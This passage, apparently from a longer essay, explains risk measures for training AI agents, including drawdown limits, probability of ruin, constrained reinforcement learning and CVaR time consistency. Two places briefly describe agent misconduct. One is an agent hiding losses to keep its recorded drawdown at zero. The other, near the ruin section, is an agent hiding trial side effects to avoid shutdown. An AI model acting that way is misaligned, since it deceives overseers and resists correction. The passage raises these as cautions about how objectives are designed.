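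The rule may still be good enough over a few months. Hsieh used 2,910 days of returns on a US stock fund and a Treasury bond fund to calculate which policies gave the highest expected final wealth. At every drawdown limit above zero that Hsieh tried, the best surplus-based policy earned more on average than the best policy that kept a fixed fraction of wealth in each fund. Over 21 and 63 trading days, a nearly constant multiplier was best. However, Hsieh assumed that no day could be worse than the worst in the data, so a worse day could break the guarantee.

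### Averaging the worst drawdowns

A limit that holds on every possible path is often too strict, and some agents have no safe option at all. Goldberg and Mahmoud's conditional expected drawdown (CED) is the average maximum drawdown over the worst fraction α of runs:

CED(α) = (1/α) ∫ q(β) dβ, with β running from 0 to α,

where q(β) is the maximum drawdown that only a fraction β of runs exceed. They measure drawdown in units of value rather than as a percentage. For a single task with policy A, 5% of runs have a drawdown of 90 and the rest have none, so CED at 10% is 45. For three tasks in a row it is about 96, because 14.3% of runs now contain at least one loss and some contain two or three. For policy B it is zero.

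CED is never negative, and it is zero for a portfolio whose value stays constant. Doubling every position doubles CED. It is convex, meaning the CED of a mixture of two portfolios is no higher than the weighted average of their CEDs. CED therefore rewards diversification and, in principle, suits standard optimization methods.

However, CED is not coherent in the sense of the previous section. Adding 10 to the value at every step leaves it unchanged, whereas a coherent measure would fall by 10. It also violates monotonicity. The peaked path of 100, 150 and 110 is never below an account that stays at 100, and it ends higher, yet it has a maximum drawdown of 40 while the flat account has none. An agent that only minimized CED could do so by doing nothing, so the measure has to be combined with expected return, either as a penalty or as a limit.

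CED is attractive mainly because it is sensitive to consecutive losses. In US stock data from 1982 to 2013, Goldberg and Mahmoud estimated how strongly each day's return carried over to the next. These estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with CED, compared with 0.52 for expected shortfall and 0.47 for volatility. The comparison somewhat favors CED because they calculated expected shortfall from single days' returns, and expected shortfall of a six-month total return would also respond to consecutive losses. Still, an agent that builds on its own earlier mistakes may well have streaks of losses, and a measure of single-step losses would miss much of that risk.

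Conditional expected drawdown (CED) doesn't account for the duration of a drawdown, which Mahmoud measures separately. Halving every stake halves the drawdown but leaves its duration the same, so an agent cannot shorten a drawdown by scaling down all its stakes equally.

### Drawdown as a training signal

To train an agent on maximum drawdown, a designer can use the general method of Nägele and colleagues from the first section. The agent's augmented state includes its current value V, the peak M and the largest fall so far D. If the aim is to maximize the final gain minus c times the maximum drawdown, the reward at each step is

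(change in V) − c × (increase in D).

Suppose c is 0.5 and the value goes from 100 to 150, 110, 130 and 115. The rewards are 50, −60, 20 and −15. They add up to −5, which is the final gain of 15 minus half the maximum drawdown of 40. Nägele and colleagues prove that this equality holds in expectation for every policy, so standard algorithms and their convergence guarantees still apply.

The last fall in this example, from 130 to 115, adds no penalty because it leaves the value 35 below the peak, and the agent has already had a drawdown of 40. An agent with this objective can therefore take more risk after a bad loss, since further falls add no penalty until the drawdown exceeds its previous maximum. A drawdown floor makes the agent more cautious after a loss, because less surplus is left to risk. For trading agents, *PPO-HRAP* (2026) penalizes each new deterioration, and *Semantic State Abstraction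 Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) penalizes the squared drawdown at every step. A penalty at every step also penalizes a long drawdown more than a short one of the same depth.

Training on CED takes one more number, because the average covers only the worst runs. The target formula for CVaR becomes

CED(α) = min over b of {b + (1/α) E[max(D − b, 0)]}.

For a fixed b, the agent receives a penalty only when its largest fall grows beyond b. The designer then has to search over values of b, as with CVaR.

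Nägele and colleagues tested their method on a simulated spacecraft that had to land without flying too fast at any point. Maximum speed, like maximum drawdown, depends only on the worst moment. Agents trained to limit maximum speed consistently found a better balance between speed and landing score than agents penalized for squared speed at every step. In another experiment, agents trading 11 stock-sector indices reached a Sharpe ratio of 13.3 on the training years when trained on the exact ratio, compared with 10.5 when trained on a common approximation, but both groups scored only about 0.5 on later years. The same could easily happen with drawdown, since a few years of history contain few deep falls, and an agent can learn to avoid those particular falls without becoming safer.

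### A week and a year

A drawdown limit that is easy to meet in a short run can be impossible to meet in a long one, because a longer run has more chances for a deep fall. Magdon-Ismail, Atiya and colleagues (2004) worked out how fast the expected maximum drawdown grows for a value that fluctuates randomly around a steady trend, in *On the maximum drawdown of a Brownian motion*. Over a long time T, the expected maximum drawdown grows in proportion to T if the trend is downward, to the square root of T if there is no trend, and only to the logarithm of T if the trend is upward.

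With no trend, the expected maximum drawdown over T years is about 1.25σ√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the change over one year. If σ is 20, this gives 3.5 for a week and 25 for a year. An agent would therefore almost never breach a drawdown limit of 20 in a one-week test, but would often breach it within a year under the same policy.

An upward trend helps, but less than one might hope. Bermin and Holm (2025), in *Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift*, derive the long-run approximation

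expected maximum drawdown ≈ R × (ln(T/τ) + 0.577), with R = σ²/(2μ) and τ = σ²/(2μ²),

where μ is the average gain per year. For an asset similar to the S&P 500, they find that one run in ten has a maximum drawdown above 52% over ten years and above 70% over 100 years. Real prices show a similar slow increase. Goldberg and Mahmoud's CED at 10% for US stocks is 47% for six-month paths, 51% for one year and 57% for five years.

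Landolfi's simulations show how much the horizon matters for strategies of different quality. The table gives the levels that one run in ten exceeds, in multiples of the yearly standard deviation. The maximum loss is the deepest fall below the starting value.

| Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown, 1 year | Maximum drawdown, 5 years | Maximum loss, 1 year | Maximum loss, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
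| 0.5 | 1.57 | 2.96 | 1.23 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 2.16 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.40 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

For a good strategy, the maximum loss from the starting value hardly depends on the length of the run, because early gains soon make a fall below that value unlikely. A designer who wants one limit for runs of any length could limit this loss instead of drawdown, but the agent could then lose everything it had gained without breaching the limit.

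A drawdown guarantee also affects short and long runs differently. Hsieh shows that if an agent always stakes the same fraction of its value, it can guarantee a drawdown limit d over N steps only by risking at most 1 − (1 − d)^(1/N) of its value per step. For a 20% limit, the maximum per step is 4.4% in a five-step run and 0.09% in a 252-step run. An agent that stakes its surplus can risk up to 20% at a new high, however long the run is, because it cuts back after each loss.

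One solution is to set the limit according to the length of the run. Magdon-Ismail and Atiya (2004), in *Maximum Drawdown*, propose scaling laws for comparing funds with track records of different lengths, and a designer could use similar rules to convert a limit for a one-week test into one for a year. But the laws depend on the trend, which is hard to estimate from a short test. Another option is to measure drawdown from the past week's peak, but that allows a slow collapse. An agent that lost 10% every week would never breach a 20% limit of this kind, yet after a year it would have only 0.4% of its value left.

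### Value and peak without money

Outside fund management, the designer first has to choose a running value. A remaining budget is easy to measure, but it only goes down, so its peak is the starting amount and a drawdown limit is just a spending cap.

A coding agent's value could be measured by the number of tests its program passes. If its best version passed 180 tests, a floor at 80% of the peak would require every later version to pass at least 144. This would rule out a large reorganization that breaks half the tests for a day, even if the result were much better. Counting only the version in use would solve this, because the agent could make its changes on a separate copy. But if the agent can restore the best version at any time, a fall in passing tests does little lasting harm. Drawdown matters more for things the agent cannot restore from a backup, such as deleted records or customers'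 trust.

A drawdown limit can also apply to a flow instead of a stock. In *Optimal Consumption-Investment for General Utility with a Drawdown Constraint* (2025), an investor's spending may not fall below a set fraction of its past maximum. Similarly, an agent that runs a service could be required to keep the quality or amount of service from falling too far below the best that users have had. This seems reasonable if users come to rely on that level, though it also gives the agent a reason to avoid improvements it might be unable to sustain.

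Some designers may not need a running value. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to maximize reward while limiting the highest cost it reaches during a run. Here, "peak" means the worst moment rather than the best, and the limit stays fixed when things go well. This suits quantities with a known danger level, such as the temperature of a machine or the number of customers without service.

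The most general quantity to track is an estimate of how well the run will turn out, which many training algorithms already compute for each state. It applies to any task, including research, but drawdown then measures bad news. Suppose a research agent thinks its approach has an 80% chance of success, then runs a test that lowers the estimate to 30%. That is a drawdown of more than 60%, even though the test did no harm and may have saved weeks of work. An agent with a drawdown limit would have a reason to skip the test. And if the task can only succeed or fail, every failed run ends with an estimate of zero and so a drawdown of 100%, which means no limit below 100% can be guaranteed unless success is certain.

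Errors in the estimated value also inflate measured drawdown, because the peak is the highest estimate so far. If the true value stays at 100 and daily estimates have a standard deviation of 5, the highest of 30 estimates will be about 110 on average. A later, accurate estimate of 100 then looks like a drawdown of 9%. Smoothing the estimates reduces this problem but delays the warning when the value really falls. Someone other than the agent should also measure the drawdown, since an agent can keep its recorded drawdown at zero by leaving out losses, as a later section discusses.

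## The case for limiting the probability of ruin

A drawdown limit prevents ruin, but it also restricts an agent that is far from ruin. If an agent's value has risen from 100 to 1,000, a floor at 80% of the peak forbids a fall to 790, although the agent could easily continue from there. A designer who mainly wants the agent to last can instead limit the probability of ruin, P(τ ≤ n), where τ is the time of ruin and n is the length of the run.

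The basic argument is that an agent that cannot continue earns nothing more. Riou and colleagues show that the expected total earnings of any sensible policy over a long run are roughly its probability of survival multiplied by what it would earn on average if ruin never stopped it. Halving the probability of survival therefore cancels out a doubling of those average earnings.

Expected return already counts those lost earnings, as the delivery robot example showed, but it can still be higher for the riskier option. Suppose an agent can earn 5 per step safely, or 10 per step with a 0.1% chance of ruin at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the safe option earns 5,000 and the risky option earns about 6,300 on average, so an agent that maximizes expected return takes the risk. This seems right if lost earnings are the only harm. A separate limit on ruin matters when ruin also does harm that the reward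 doesn't measure, or when the agent's work would have continued past the horizon used in training.

### How small risks add up

With the risky method in this example, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability of ruin is about 63%. To lower that to 5%, the designer would have to reduce the risk per step to about 0.005%.

Short tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. A tester who watched 20 runs of 10 steps would have an 82% chance of seeing no failure. The same arithmetic applies to copies of an agent. If 1,000 independent copies each have a 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance that at least one fails is again 63%.

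An agent that faces a constant risk of ruin at each step is certain to be ruined eventually. It can last indefinitely only if that risk falls over time, for example because its budget grows.

### Gambler's ruin

Consider an agent that wins one unit with probability 0.51 at each step and otherwise loses one. Let q be the probability that its budget ever falls one unit below the current level. Either the agent loses now, or it wins and later falls by two units, which has probability q². Therefore

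q = 0.49 + 0.51q²,

which has the solutions 1 and 0.49/0.51. The smaller one is correct when the odds favor the agent. Ruin from a budget of B requires B such falls, so its probability is

P(ruin) = (0.49/0.51)ᴮ.

This gives a ruin probability of 67% for a budget of 10, 14% for 50 and 1.8% for 100. Every 17 extra units roughly halve the probability. If the chance of winning is 50% or less, ruin is certain whatever the budget.

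Insurers face a similar problem, because they pay claims of varying sizes out of premiums and a reserve. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg began the mathematical study of their ruin in 1903. A bound named after him applies when the gains X at each step are independent and have the same distribution:

P(ruin) ≤ e^(−RB), where R is the positive number for which E[e^(−RX)] = 1.

The bound is exact for the agent above. Policy A gains 10 in 95% of runs and loses 90 in the rest, which gives an R of about 0.0137. An agent that starts with 500 and repeats A forever therefore has at most about a 0.1% chance of ruin.

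R is also the level of constant absolute risk aversion at which an agent is indifferent to the gamble. So an agent with risk aversion a that accepts only gambles it prefers to declining has a probability of ruin of at most e^(−aB), even if it keeps switching between gambles. With a = 0.01, the main example in Forethought's proposal, and a budget of B = 500, the bound is 0.7%. A designer can therefore limit the probability of ruin with a concave utility function alone, though the agent will refuse some gambles that a direct limit would allow.

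The economist A. D. Roy brought the idea to investment in 1952 with his safety-first rule, which minimizes the probability that a portfolio ends below a disaster level d. Investors rarely know the whole distribution of returns, so Roy used a bound that needs only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ:

P(Z ≤ d) ≤ σ²/(μ − d)².

An investor can minimize this bound by maximizing (μ − d)/σ. For policy A and a disaster level of −50, the bound is 16%, while the true probability is 5%. Roy's rule covers a single period, so it does not bound the probability that an agent acting at every step meets disaster before the period ends.

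### Doing nothing and betting everything

Minimizing the probability of ruin is a poor objective on its own. The agent with a budget of 10 and a 67% chance of ruin can reduce that chance to 1.8% by staking a tenth of a unit each time, because its budget then covers 100 stakes, and it can reduce the chance to zero by never betting.

If the agent has to reach a target to survive, the same objective can have the opposite effect. Suppose an operator will shut down a project unless the agent turns 100 into 200. The table gives its chance of success with even-money bets:

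| Chance of winning each bet | Repeated stakes of 1 | One stake of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% | 51% |
| 49% | 2% | 49% |

Over many small bets, an agent's advantage builds up if the odds are favorable, and its disadvantage builds up if they are not. An agent facing unfavorable odds should therefore bet as few times as possible. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed in 1965 that bold play, which means always staking everything or just enough to reach the target, gives the best chance of reaching a target in unfavorable games. Roy's rule can have a similar effect on an investor who trades continuously. Without a requirement on the average return, the investor rushes to reach the disaster level and borrows heavily to do so.

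Most proposals therefore limit the probability of ruin and maximize something else:

maximize E[Z] subject to P(τ ≤ n) ≤ δ,

where the designer chooses δ, the acceptable probability of ruin. An agent that does nothing satisfies the limit but earns nothing, so it has a reason to work. The limit takes no account of how large a loss is once it causes ruin, a weakness that a later section takes up.

### Safe on average, probably safe, always safe

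*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to state such a limit. They differ mainly in whether the limit holds on average over runs, with probability 1 − δ, or almost surely (with probability one).

An example from Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, shows how much this matters. An agent can take a risky route with a reward of 8 and a safety cost of 5, or a safe route with a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The cost limit is 4. If the agent may choose at random, its best policies are as follows:

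| The cost must stay within 4 | How often the agent takes the risky route | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| on average | 50% of runs | 5.5 |
| with probability 90% | 10% of runs | 3.5 |
| almost surely | never | 3 |

The limit on average cost allows half of all runs to exceed it. However, training may not find the best mixture of routes. A common method subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of cost, so the agent prefers the risky route when λ is below 2.5 and the safe one when λ is above 2.5. In Jiang and colleagues' version, there are two risky routes and the agent must take each at least 10% of the time, so it earns 4 when the penalty is large enough. Jiang and colleagues propose penalizing only the runs that exceed the limit, which leads to the same policy once λ is above 1.

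Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, warn that a limit on average harm also allows dangerous behavior in situations the agent rarely meets. Their method instead limits the expected future harm from every situation the agent can reach, and gives the task's reward less weight when danger is likely. The method cut collisions by a third for a simulated walking robot and at least halved violations in a driving simulator, without a large loss of reward.

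The phrase "with high probability" can also mislead. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it describes the chance that every policy used during learning meets a limit on average cost, so individual runs can still exceed the limit.

Ruin happens at most once per run, so the average number of ruins per run equals the probability of ruin, and limiting one limits the other. A designer can count ruin as 1 and require the average count to stay below δ, which standard algorithms can handle. For other kinds of danger, such as a robot leaning too far, one bad run may contain many unsafe steps. The average number of unsafe steps per run is then larger than the probability of ever being unsafe, so limiting the average is stricter than necessary. If a typical bad run has 20 unsafe steps, a limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per run on average allows only one bad run in 400.

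In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) accept this extra strictness because training on the probability limit itself tended to stall. A single signal for the whole run may have given the agent too little information. They give each of the n steps an allowance of δ/n, so with δ = 5% and 500 steps, the agent may be unsafe on average 0.01% of the time. At every update, their algorithm finds the change that would most improve the reward, then makes the closest change that it predicts will keep the policy within the limit.

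The algorithm taught a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl in simulation. In walking, it had far fewer violations than PPO and reached a similar final reward. The trained policies also worked on real hardware, including a drone that dodged moving obstacles. PPO with a safety penalty did about as well at squatting, but only with the right penalty, which is hard to know in advance.

Discounting later steps weakens the theoretical guarantee because late failures count for less. Mestres and colleagues found that training worked better with discounting, but by their formula, a discount of 1% per step over 500 steps weakens the guarantee about thirtyfold, so a 5% limit guarantees nothing. The problem gets worse for agents that run for weeks. A designer can compensate by setting a stricter limit, but this makes the agent more cautious.

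### Tracking the remaining budget

An agent with an almost-sure limit on its total damage needs memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can go left, which earns a reward but does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. If the user allows three units of damage, the best policy is to go left three times and then right. An agent that observes only its current position cannot count its moves, so its only safe policy is to go right immediately.

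Adding the remaining damage budget to the state solves this. Castellano and colleagues then calculate the smallest budget with which each action is safe:

k(s, a) = the maximum, over possible next states s′, of {damage on the way to s′ + the smallest k(s′, a′) over next actions a′}.

The agent may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least k, much as in Hsieh's rule for drawdown floors. The calculation depends only on which outcomes are possible, so a one-in-a-billion accident counts as much as a likely one. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also adds the remaining budget to the state, for agents that learn only from recorded data.

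*Saute RL* enforces an almost-sure limit by making the reward infinitely negative once the budget runs out. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that almost-sure limits can cause problems in dynamic programming, which computes each state's value from those of the states that may follow. If every available action has some chance of exceeding the budget, they all have an expected return of negative infinity, and the agent cannot pick the least dangerous one.

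A milder penalty avoids this. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study an agent that runs without resets and has to meet a safety requirement on average over time. The agent tracks its total violation so far, z, and receives a penalty that starts gently when z rises above zero, then grows in proportion to z. They prove that the total violation over T steps grows only about as fast as the square root of T, so the violation per step shrinks toward zero. However, safe steps push z below zero, where there is no penalty, so after a long run of safe steps an agent could do a lot of harm before the penalty started. That may be acceptable for something like average power use, but not for irreversible damage.

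### Learning on a limited budget

An agent that learns while it operates has to survive its mistakes. In the simplest model of such learning, the multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose payoffs it doesn't know. In *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, Perotto, Vakili and colleagues (2021) gave agents a budget of 10 units and a choice of ten arms. Each choice won or lost one unit, and the arms' chances of winning ranged from 45% to 55%. They simulated each method of choosing arms 2,000 times for up to 5,000 steps.

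An agent that always played the best arm survived in 86% of runs, close to the 87% from the gambler's ruin formula. Thompson sampling, a standard method whose long-run earnings are nearly the best possible when there is no risk of ruin, survived in only 36%. UCB1, another standard method, survived in 25%, the same as an agent that always played the worst of the profitable arms. UCB1 tries every arm many times at the start, when losses are most likely to ruin the agent. Much cruder methods, such as usually playing the arm with the best average so far, survived about as often as Thompson sampling and had better results overall.

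Riou and colleagues explain why survival and earnings can require different choices. Suppose one arm wins a unit 10% of the time, loses one 5% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Another wins a unit 55% of the time and loses one 45% of the time. The second arm earns twice as much on average, but starting from a budget of 10, it has a 13% chance of ruin, against 0.1% for the first. Survival depends on the ratio of wins to losses, while average earnings depend on the difference between them. A good policy plays the first arm until it has built up a reserve and then switches to the second, whose chance of ruin from a budget of 50 is below 0.01%.

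No policy for this problem is best in every case, because whatever the agent tries first, there are arms for which a different start would have been much better. Riou and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other can beat in some cases without doing worse in others, and they prove that one of their own, which concentrates on survival first and explores later, has this property. If an agent knows how many steps are left, can lose at most one unit per step, and has a budget larger than the number of steps left, ruin is impossible and it can simply maximize expected return.

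Simulation avoids much of this problem because ruin there wastes only computing time. The results apply mainly to agents that keep learning after deployment, or that must learn which tools and suppliers to trust while spending real money.

### Reaching a goal without entering danger

Most agents have a task to finish as well as dangers to avoid. In a reach-avoid problem, a run succeeds if the agent reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe region. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) train agents to succeed with probability at least p at the lowest possible cost. An agent can no longer meet the requirement by doing nothing, because it would never reach the goal.

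The method uses certificates, functions that give a lower bound on the probability of success from each state. In the simplest version, the value is 1 at the goal, 0 in the unsafe region, and elsewhere slightly less than the average value of the next state, for example 99% of it. A run that succeeds after T steps counts as 0.99ᵀ instead of 1, so the certificate never overstates the chance of success. The bound is almost useless for long tasks. If success is certain but takes 300 steps, the certificate guarantees only about a 5% chance of success.

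Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of 0.99ᵀ over successful runs. The corrected estimate is no longer a guaranteed bound, so the trained agents have no certificate. Pan and colleagues also give the agent more informative signals far from the goal, which raised success rates in four simulated tasks from 32–47% to 78–94%.

On two navigation tasks, their agents succeeded in 78% and 89% of runs, compared with 62% and 74% for an earlier reach-avoid method with the same amount of training. In a test with a hopping robot, the results depended strongly on p. At p = 0 the robot barely moved, because standing still minimized cost. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while values of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply for little further gain.

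These failure rates are far too high if the unsafe region represents ruin. The method also has a problem when no policy can reach p, because it then maximizes the probability of success regardless of cost. An agent facing bad odds would therefore have the same reason to play boldly as the gambler who needs 200.

### Who decides what counts as ruin

In all these models someone defines ruin in advance. For a clinical trial it is the ethics committee, and for Castellano and colleagues' damage budget it is the user. An exhausted budget is easy to recognize, but it may not be the event that matters most. An operator can add more money after an agent spends its last dollar, but if the agent deletes a customer's only database, the customer may go out of business even though the agent can keep working.

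Ruin therefore has to be defined for a particular party. The people who would bear the loss are usually best placed to define it, since only they know things such as whether a backup exists and how long they could manage without the data. A developer with thousands of customers can't ask each of them about every file, and would probably need a cautious default that customers can relax.

A designer can avoid listing every disaster by requiring that the agent always be able to undo what it has done. Wachi and colleagues mention a method from 2012 that allows an agent to explore only while it can guarantee a return to its initial safe state. Under this rule, an agent could delete a database only if it had a way to restore it. But an agent cannot unsend an email or take back a payment, so a strict version would rule out most useful work, and someone still has to decide which irreversible actions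 are harmless.

A breach of trust is harder to define because it may not happen at a single moment. Customers might forgive one leaked document but leave after the third, and the agent may not find out for months. A designer can instead limit something observable, such as the number of unauthorized disclosures, but then has to guess how many disclosures customers will tolerate.

Defining ruin as the agent being shut down would be a mistake. In a clinical trial, stopping early protects the patients, and an agent running the trial would have a reason to hide their side effects if it tried to minimize the chance of being stopped.

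## Whether an agent can keep to such an objective as events unfold

A designer who trains an agent on CVaR must choose whether to apply it once to the whole run or reapply it as the run goes on. The choice makes no difference for expected return. With CVaR, an agent can choose the best plan at the start and later, using the same objective, prefer a different action from the one the plan calls for.

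### A plan that reverses itself

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows this with two choices and a tail level of 10%. At the start, the agent can quit and lose 4 for certain, or continue. If it continues, there is a 90% chance that the run ends with a gain of 2. Otherwise, the agent chooses between 0 for certain and a gamble that gains 1 with probability 90% and loses 2 with probability 10%.

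| Plan | Possible results | CVaR at the start | CVaR at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, then take 0 | 2 (90%), 0 (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| Continue, then gamble | 2 (90%), 1 (9%), −2 (1%) | 0.7 | −2 |

The worst tenth of all runs are exactly the runs that reach the fork. From the start, only the average result at the fork matters, so the agent plans to take the gamble, which averages 0.7, over the sure 0. Once the agent is at the fork, the worst tenth of what can still happen is the loss of 2, so it prefers the sure 0, even though the plan already allowed for everything it has learned.

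Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, define time consistency, the property that fails here. Suppose two plans are identical up to some time, and from then on the first is at least as good as the second in every situation that might arise. A time-consistent measure must then rank the first at least as high as the second at the start. In the example, taking 0 is better at the only point where the plans differ, yet the plan that includes it is ranked worse at the start.

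### Reapply, commit or nest

The designer can let the agent reapply CVaR at 10% whenever it makes a decision. The agent then takes 0 at the fork, and its CVaR from the start is 0 instead of 0.7. Reapplying a limit on ruin has the opposite effect and lets the agent take too much risk. An agent that may run a 5% risk of ruin each week can have a 19% chance of ruin over four weeks.

An agent can avoid the reversal by committing to the target that the CVaR formula gives at the start, as in Bäuerle and Ott's construction. With a target of 1.5, taking 0 at the fork leaves a shortfall of 1.5, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 0.8, so the agent gambles as planned. Gagne and Dayan describe the same commitment as a change in the tail level, which rises from 10% at the start to 100% at the fork.

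With nesting, the agent works backwards from the end and applies CVaR at every step to the value of the next state:

V(s) = max over actions of CVaR(α) of {reward + V(next state)}.

At the fork, the gamble is worth −2 and the sure option 0, so the fork is worth 0. Continuing is therefore also worth 0, and the agent's later choice matches its plan. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, find in the same example that an agent using nesting takes the sure option at any tail level up to 30%. They favor nesting because it keeps plans consistent, and they train neural networks on nested measures using only complete runs, whereas an earlier method of theirs also had to simulate extra steps from every state the agent visited.

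Nesting can make an agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend the example so that either action at the fork has a 10% chance of leading to a further state. From there the agent has a 10% chance of reaching a last state, where it loses 5 with probability 10% and otherwise loses nothing. At a tail level of 10%, the last state is worth −5. Reaching it is the worst tenth of what can happen from the state before, so that state is also worth −5. The same reasoning gives −5 for the fork and for continuing at the start. The nested agent therefore quits, accepting a certain loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5. Continuing and choosing the sure option at the fork would have given it a CVaR of −0.005 over the whole run.

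In a simulated grid with a tail level of 18%, the three approaches lead to different behavior. The agent gains 3 if it leaves on the right, loses 2 if it leaves on the left, and loses 15 if it slips off the bottom. Moving right doubles the chance of slipping down a row. The committed agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row, although an agent that started there with the same tail level would head left. The agent that reapplies CVaR starts toward the right but stops heading that way after a slip. The nested agent heads left from the start. The comparison is a little unfair to nesting, because 18% at every step is a far more cautious setting than 18% for the whole run.

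A designer can raise the tail level to compensate, but no single setting works well for long runs. At tail level α, nested CVaR can multiply the weight of a bad sequence by up to 1/α at each step. Over 500 steps, even a tail level of 99% allows a factor of about 150. CVaR at 10% over a whole run allows a factor of at most ten, and to match that limit the designer would need a tail level of about 99.5% per step. The agent would then give a single dangerous step less than 0.5% extra weight, which is almost no protection if the disaster depends on one action.

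Nested CVaR's adjustments multiply across steps, which is useful when a simulator may be slightly wrong everywhere. If each step toward a disaster is 10% more likely in reality than in the simulator, nested CVaR at about 91% allows for the error over any number of steps, while CVaR at 10% for the whole run is no longer enough at 25 steps.

Nesting also makes an agent's caution depend on when it receives information. If a single draw decided the whole run, with possible results of 2, 1 and −2 in the same proportions as in the table, nested CVaR would be 0.7. If the agent first learned whether it had reached the fork and then had to gamble, nested CVaR would be −2. The agent would give up as much as 2.7 to avoid learning this partway through. Dividing the same task into more steps can therefore make a software agent more cautious.

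### Paying to bind oneself

Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of agent in such cases. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best at each point, without asking whether it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan given those. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out. In Gagne and Dayan's first example, the naive and sophisticated agents both end up with the sure 0 at the fork, and only the resolute agent achieves the CVaR of 0.7.

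The sophisticated agent can also be exploited. Suppose that before the run starts, someone offers to remove the sure option at the fork for a fee of 0.5. The agent knows that without the deal it would take the sure option, which gives a CVaR of 0. With the option removed, its CVaR is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so it pays. Yet whatever happens, it ends up with 0.5 less than if it had refused the offer and gambled at the fork.

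This is a money pump, and a version of it works against any sophisticated agent whose preference between two options reverses when both are mixed with the same third option, which violates independence. Here the third option is the 90% chance of gaining 2. A deployed agent may never meet anyone who makes such offers, but it might waste effort binding itself in other ways, for example by deleting a fallback that it expects to use later.

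A resolute agent refuses the offer and gambles at the fork. Critics object that when the time comes, a resolute agent must either act against its own preferences or change them, and changing them does not defend the original ones. This objection seems weaker for a trained policy than for a person, because the designer chooses the policy's objective, and a policy that acts on a stored target has no separate preference to overcome at the fork. But an agent that loses the record between sessions and replans each time will behave like the naive agent, whatever its designer intended.

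### Buchak's defense and the long run

The fullest defense of violating independence is Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*. Buchak thinks the usual choices in the Allais case are reasonable as they stand, and rejects both the view that they are mistakes and attempts to redescribe the outcomes until expected utility fits. Buchak accepts that maximizing expected utility is rational, as Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, but denies that every alternative is irrational.

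Buchak's theory is a form of the rank-dependent utility that Forethought rejects. It allows two people who agree on the probabilities and on how good each outcome is to differ reasonably in their caution. With utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, ordered from worst to best, a gamble's risk-weighted utility is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …,

where pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, and r is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious person has r(p) = p². CVaR is the special case in which r(p) is zero up to p = 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1. For policy A at a tail level of 10%, r(0.95) is 0.5, and the formula gives −90 + 0.5 × 100 = −40, as before. Anyone who accepts Buchak's argument therefore has a defense of CVaR as well.

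Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that risk-weighted utility theory fails to offer a real alternative to expected utility theory once an agent faces many choices. Her example is a bet Samuelson offered a colleague, with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100. The colleague refused one bet but said he would take a hundred. Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² gives the same preferences, valuing one bet at −$25 and a hundred at $4,004.56. But if the bets come one per day, a sophisticated agent refuses each of them. It would refuse the last bet, so on the day before it in effect faces a single bet and refuses that too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first day. This agent would pay up to $4,004.56 to bind itself to accept all the bets, whereas a resolute agent accepts them without needing to bind itself.

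CVaR has the same pattern. At a tail level of 10%, it values one bet at −$100 and a hundred together at about $2,370. Nested CVaR at the same level values the hundred bets at −$10,000, the result of losing every one, which has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. The nested agent has no reason to bind itself in advance, because it would reject the series at the start as well as later on. It is consistent, but it never benefits from independent risks averaging out over a run.

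A drawback of commitment is that the agent's choices depend on how many bets it considers together. With r(p) = p², an agent that considers the bets two at a time refuses them, and one that considers them three at a time accepts. Thoma argues that a rational agent should look as far ahead as it can, and that a resolute agent who does this treats small gambles almost exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would. If agents may instead choose how far ahead to look, the risk function no longer describes a stable attitude to risk. A designer using CVaR has the same problem, because a tail level of 10% means little until the designer decides whether a run is a task, a day or a month.

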